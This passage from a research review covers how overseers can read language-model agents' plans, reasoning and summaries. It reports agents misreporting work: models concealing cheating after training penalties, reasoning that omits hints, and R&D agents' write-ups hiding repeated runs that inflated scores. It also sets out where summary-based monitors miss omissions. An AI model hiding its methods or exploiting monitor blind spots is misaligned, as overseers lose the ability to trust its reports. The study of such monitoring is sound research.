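Some of the disagreement may come from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but that word determines the rhyme. A model that only attends to that word when a rhyme is due would respond to this steering without planning anything. Steering at the line break, which comes after that word, had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

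This fits what Ma and Rui later found in Gemma-3-27B. They traced the model's use of the rhyme at the line break to five attention heads, components that copy information between positions in the text. Replacing the output of these heads reproduced about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activations at the line break.

How much these models plan remains open, because looking back at the end of the line would not explain why its middle prepares for the rhyme. Either way, a rhyme is one target about eight tokens away, which is much simpler than a series of subgoals in a long task.

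### Replications and extensions in 2026

There is little independent evidence for the metacontroller so far. The PyPI page for *metacontroller-pytorch*, an open-source version of the system, credits a contributor with replicating the readable division into segments in BabyAI, another grid world. The page gives no scores and does not mention a replication of the reinforcement learning results.

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest reasoning in language models as the next application. *INTACT* (2026) uses a related design that freezes the language model and trains only an added encoder. The encoder produces blocks of vectors that replace written reasoning steps, and reinforcement learning then refines it. Each block has a fixed size, so the system has nothing like the gate that decides how long a code should last. Replacing readable steps with vectors that need decoding also makes oversight harder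 in one respect.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes each subgoal as readable text and decides whether to keep it or switch to another. Because this design builds the abstraction into the agent, the paper doesn't show whether an ordinary language model has subgoals of its own.

### What known subgoals leave untested

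Kobayashi and colleagues could check their results because they had built every task from a short list of subgoals. No such list exists when a language-model agent repairs software. The agent's goals may overlap or contain smaller goals, and people may disagree about where one ends. If a metacontroller divided the agent's run into segments, researchers would have no correct segmentation to compare them with.

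The coloured cells also make it easy to time the gate's opening. Every colour the robot reaches without ending the run completes a subgoal, so a gate that opened whenever the robot stepped on a colour would have perfect timing, even with no information about what the robot was trying to do. The grid is slightly harder because the gate has to stay closed at the first colour of each pair, but the same four colours always come second.

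A better test would include agents that abandon a subgoal halfway with no visible sign of the change. An overseer would most need a warning in these cases, but the metacontroller learned from nearly optimal runs in which agents rarely turned back, so these experiments provide little evidence about them.

Another open question is whose subgoal the probes decode. The researchers ran recordings of experts through the model, so the probes decode the model's estimate of what the expert was pursuing. A language model predicting the next line of a crime novel might likewise represent the murderer's plan without pursuing it. The controllers can redirect the model's own behaviour by changing its activations. To monitor an agent, researchers would also have to show that a probe can decode the agent's subgoal during its own runs, before its actions reveal it.

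## Plans and summaries in language-model agents

Kobayashi and colleagues found unnamed subgoals inside sequence models, but agents built on language models often write their subgoals in ordinary sentences before they act. People can read these sentences, but the agent may not follow them, and a long run can produce more text than anyone has time to read.

### Subgoals in ordinary language

An early version of this idea used instructions from people. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023) paired two people in a simulated 3D world. One typed instructions, and the other carried them out by controlling a character. The task was to reach an apple behind a gate, which opened only when the character put an object of the matching colour on a sensor.

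The researchers trained a low-level network to imitate the people who carried out instructions, then froze it. A high-level network learned to give it an instruction every eight time steps by minimising

$$L = w_{BC}\, L_{BC} + w_{RL}\, L_{RL}$$

The first term is lower when the instructions resemble those that people gave, and the second is lower when the instructions lead to the apple. With either term alone, the agent learned none of the four tasks. A single network given the same data chose movements directly. It learned the easier tasks but failed at the harder ones, where the agent had to explore to find out which object it needed.

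Freezing the lower network makes the upper network's instructions easier to interpret. If the two had trained together, "pick up the red block" could have come to stand for a different action. With the lower network fixed, the upper one can use only instructions that already work, though it can still learn to use them in ways a reader would not guess. On the harder tasks it often issued "Drop it", possibly to correct the lower network's mistakes, such as picking up the wrong object.

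Language models already contain a lot of information about how people divide up tasks, so they can choose subgoals without this kind of data. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, had a language model choose among a robot's ready-made skills. The robot gives each skill $o$ a score in state $s$:

$$\text{score}(o) = p(o \mid \text{task}) \times p(\text{success} \mid s, o)$$

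The language model supplies the first factor, how well the skill's description fits the task, and a learned value function supplies the second, the skill's chance of success. In the grid with the key, the door and the exit, a language model might rate "go to the exit" at 0.6 and "fetch the key" at 0.3. If the door is locked, the chance of success might be 0.01 for the exit and 0.9 for the key. Multiplying the factors gives scores of 0.006 and 0.27, so the agent fetches the key. An observer can use these numbers to explain why the agent rejected the exit, and the explanation is faithful because the numbers determine the choice. They don't explain why the language model rated the exit at 0.6.

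### Skills and rewards written as code

A language model can also write the skills. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had a model write short programs to play Minecraft. The system runs each program, returns any error messages to the model so it can try again, and stores working programs in a library, where later programs can call them.

A skill written as a program is unusually easy to inspect, because the program is the policy. A reviewer can check whether a program called "fetch the key" looks for a vase before it picks a route. The model chose the name, so the name doesn't prove what the program does. A program that calls ten others also takes some effort to follow.

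Other systems train a policy on a reward that the language model writes as code. Klissarov and colleagues treat this approach separately in their survey. Only the objective is readable in these systems. A reward of 1 for holding the key takes one line of code, but the policy trained on it is still a neural network. SCALAR similarly has readable operators above trained policies.

### One lead and 999 helpers

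Many current agents write a plan, split it and hand the parts to other copies of the same model. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

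Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, report a much larger team. Its task was to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Mathematicians have had a proof since 1995, but the agents had to write one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The run worked like this:

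1. The researchers supplied 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 intermediate milestones. They added a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from an earlier computer-checked proof.
2. They made one agent the lead and 999 agents helpers. The lead's instructions were to split the problem and assign the parts. Helpers were to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear.
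3. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the actions afterwards.
4. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.
5. They submitted proofs to a shared collection of files, where an automatic grader checked them.
6. The software sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, each with encouragement to keep going.

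The team finished in 28.7 hours, while the earlier proof took dozens of agents 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. The new run used a third as many tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long. This comparison favors the new, larger team because it had a newer model and the first project's milestones and lemmas.

That first project shows more clearly what a written plan contributes. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents could use it to look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. Like the preconditions in a symbolic plan, the graph lets a reader see what each piece of work is for.

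The agents' schedule was much less informative than their graph. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, includes several of their time estimates. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan estimated one to three weeks for the rest of one major argument, which the agents finished that evening. On the tenth day, a step rated at "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes. Another estimate was too low. An agent had labelled a lemma "days", but a second agent noticed that its proof relied on a theorem rated at months. A person who used the plan to decide when to check on the agents would have checked at the wrong times.

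How a team divides its work also affects how well it does. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, gave the same model 23 hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a team organised in phases solved 78%. The phased team explored alternatives instead of settling into one line of reasoning, and checked promising answers together. The set was small, so the gap between the two teams is only five problems. As with the simulated robots in earlier research, an organised team's better results don't show that its written plan accurately describes what each agent does.

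### Whether agents follow their plans

Proofs are a special case because a computer can check each finished part. In most other work, an overseer who relies on a plan needs to know whether the agent carries it out. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs. SWE-agent's instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and validate the fix.

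The researchers measured compliance as

$$PC = (PPC \times POC \times PPF)^{1/3}$$

$PPC$ is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out. $POC$ measures how many phases it began in the right order, and $PPF$ falls when the agent does things outside the plan. In one run, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before looking through the code. Three of the four phases were in the right order, so $POC$ was 0.75. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, its overall score was 0.91, even though it failed to fix the bug.

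The four models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug. DeepSeek-V3 almost never added phases, but it often omitted some or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely.

Liu and colleagues then changed the plan to see what difference it made:

| Change to the plan | Effect |
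|---|---|
| Removed entirely | Agents fell back on habits from training and fixed fewer bugs |
| One phase removed | Performance fell, even if the agent usually skipped that phase |
| Sensible extra phases added early | Performance could fall |
| Repeated every five steps | Fewer departures from the plan and more bugs fixed |

A poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan, so the text of a plan affects what agents do, though it does not control them. Agents given no plan (the first row) still followed a workflow that partly overlapped with the standard one. Monitoring an agent by comparing its actions with a plan can therefore mislead, because the actions can match for reasons unrelated to the plan. On a harder set of bugs, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, compliance was 13% lower on average.

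People wrote that plan, and an agent might treat its own plan differently. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, asked language models to write a plan near the start of household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. They recorded a run, then fed the model the same history of actions and observations with the plan removed. Before each action, they compared the model's activations with the plan, $h_A$, and without it, $h_B$:

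$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(h_A, h_B)$$

The contrast is 0 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction. For Llama-3.1-70B, it averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. A smaller Llama model showed a similar drop.

The experiment does not establish that the model forgets its plan after one step. The agent chose the first action with the plan in view, and that action appears in both histories, so the plan can still influence the agent indirectly. The histories also differ in length, and Mehta and Datta did not separate the effect of length from that of the plan's content. In Qwen3, which reasons at length before acting, the contrast grew during the run.

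They also tested what happens when an agent has to drop old messages to save space. With its full history, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs. Success fell to 22.0% when it kept only its basic instructions and the four latest messages, and was 20.7% when it kept the plan as well. So the plan was a poor substitute for the record of what the agent had seen and done, and presumably would be for a reviewer who kept only the plan.

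### Contradicting an agent's reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before each action, and an overseer can read this too. A simple way to test whether the reasoning affects the action is to alter it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers stopped a model at 240 points in its reasoning about moves on a grid. At each point, they added one of three sentences and made the model choose a move immediately. The added sentence was either a claim that the model's second choice was correct, a neutral statement, or a statement supporting its first choice.

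The contradicting sentence shifted the model's preference mainly because of its meaning, not simply because text was added. Its effect was weaker later in the reasoning (a correlation of −0.44 with position). The model was usually more confident at later positions, but its confidence explained only a little of the effect after controlling for position.

Written reasoning can therefore change what an agent does, especially early in the process. Late in the process, some of the text may describe a choice the model has already made. The experiment inserted a sentence naming a specific move, so it tests whether a model responds to a direct suggestion, not whether the model's own sentences include everything that influences it.

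### The dispute over reading an agent's reasoning

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested directly whether models' written reasoning omits things that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Critics of relying on written reasoning take results like these to show that an overseer cannot rule out an influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

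Defenders of monitoring point out that a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that models need written reasoning as a working memory for sufficiently hard tasks, so a harmful plan that takes many steps is likely to leave traces. They consider monitoring imperfect but worth preserving. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model monitor another that was learning to write software. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning as well as its actions.

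Baker and colleagues also found that developers can lose this advantage by penalising the model during training for reasoning about cheating. The model eventually stopped mentioning cheating but kept doing it.

Chen and colleagues measured how often reasoning omits a simple influence, while Baker and colleagues measured how often it exposes a more complicated scheme, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. An agent's reasoning seems to be good evidence of a problem when it reveals one, but weak evidence that there is no problem when it doesn't. Even its value as evidence of a problem depends on how developers train the model.

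### Summaries of summaries

A reviewer can't read all the reasoning in a long run, let alone in the runs of 1,000 agents. Hierarchical summarisation divides the record into pieces, summarises each piece, then summarises the summaries. The run of 13 million tokens that Pilditch and colleagues examined would make 130 pieces of 100,000 tokens. At 300 tokens each, the summaries would total 39,000 tokens, which a language model could condense into a single page. A reviewer who noticed something odd on that page could read the summary of the relevant piece, then the original text.

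*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used the method after it released a model that can operate a computer. The goal was to detect misuse that is invisible in any single interaction. For example, clicking a button on a website may be part of a software test, or one of thousands of clicks meant to defraud advertisers.

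A language model first condenses each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the languages used. Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from the same user, fit into one request, and the model writes a report on the overall pattern. In the report, the model rates the potential harm and cites representative interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the report suggests misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

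The model also had instructions to flag harm that was not on its list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. A policy graph with a fixed list of desires could not have flagged harm outside that list.

Anthropic staff compared a sample of first-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine whether there was harm. Both figures include summaries with minor deficiencies. These are good results for a model from 2024, but at this error rate a report based on 300 interactions would include about 12 inaccurate summaries.

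Sumers and colleagues give no comparable figures for the upper-level reports, which are harder to grade because they involve more inference. They found the reports "highly reliable" in practice. But reviewers checked the originals only when a report suggested misuse, so they were much more likely to find false alarms than missed cases. Checking the originals behind a random sample of harmless-looking reports would help measure how often the reports miss misuse.

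The citations are arguably the most useful part for an overseer because they point to the moments behind each claim, which landmarks and policy graphs don't normally do. But citations don't help with omissions. If the first-level summary of an office task leaves out a comment the agent added without permission, the higher-level summaries can't mention it either, and readers have no reason to look for it.

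### Agents' reports on themselves

At the end of a task, an agent often writes an account of what it did. This account resembles a summary, but the agent under review wrote it, and training may have rewarded that agent for appearing to succeed.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

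Fable 5 and Sol's write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If a useless method's scores vary at random around an average, the best of ten runs will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above that average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats briefly and for only some of its measurements, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both described their techniques in detail, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

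Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The problem was what they left out, which the transcripts revealed but checking each sentence for accuracy would not have. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Both models had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. It remains unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but in this case the models were much more candid in their reasoning than in their write-ups.

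Agents can also report carefully. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, a member of the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalised. According to the Anthropic timeline, an agent replied that each of about 30,000 statements had passed its own check, but an independent check of the whole proof was still to come. Earlier that day, another agent had announced that a lemma it had approved as a reviewer was false. A colleague had found the counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

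These examples are encouraging, but they are not a fair sample, because the model itself chose most of the excerpts in the timeline. The agents also had Lean to check their proofs, while the researchers at Epoch had no such checker and had to go through each result themselves.

Reports matter even more in a team, where a lead agent may know about its helpers' work only from their notes. If a helper leaves out a failed experiment, the lead can pass on the omission without intending to mislead, and a summary based on the lead's report will repeat it. A hierarchical summary is therefore safer if its lowest level comes from the recorded actions and results, with the agents' own accounts kept separate so a reviewer can compare the two.
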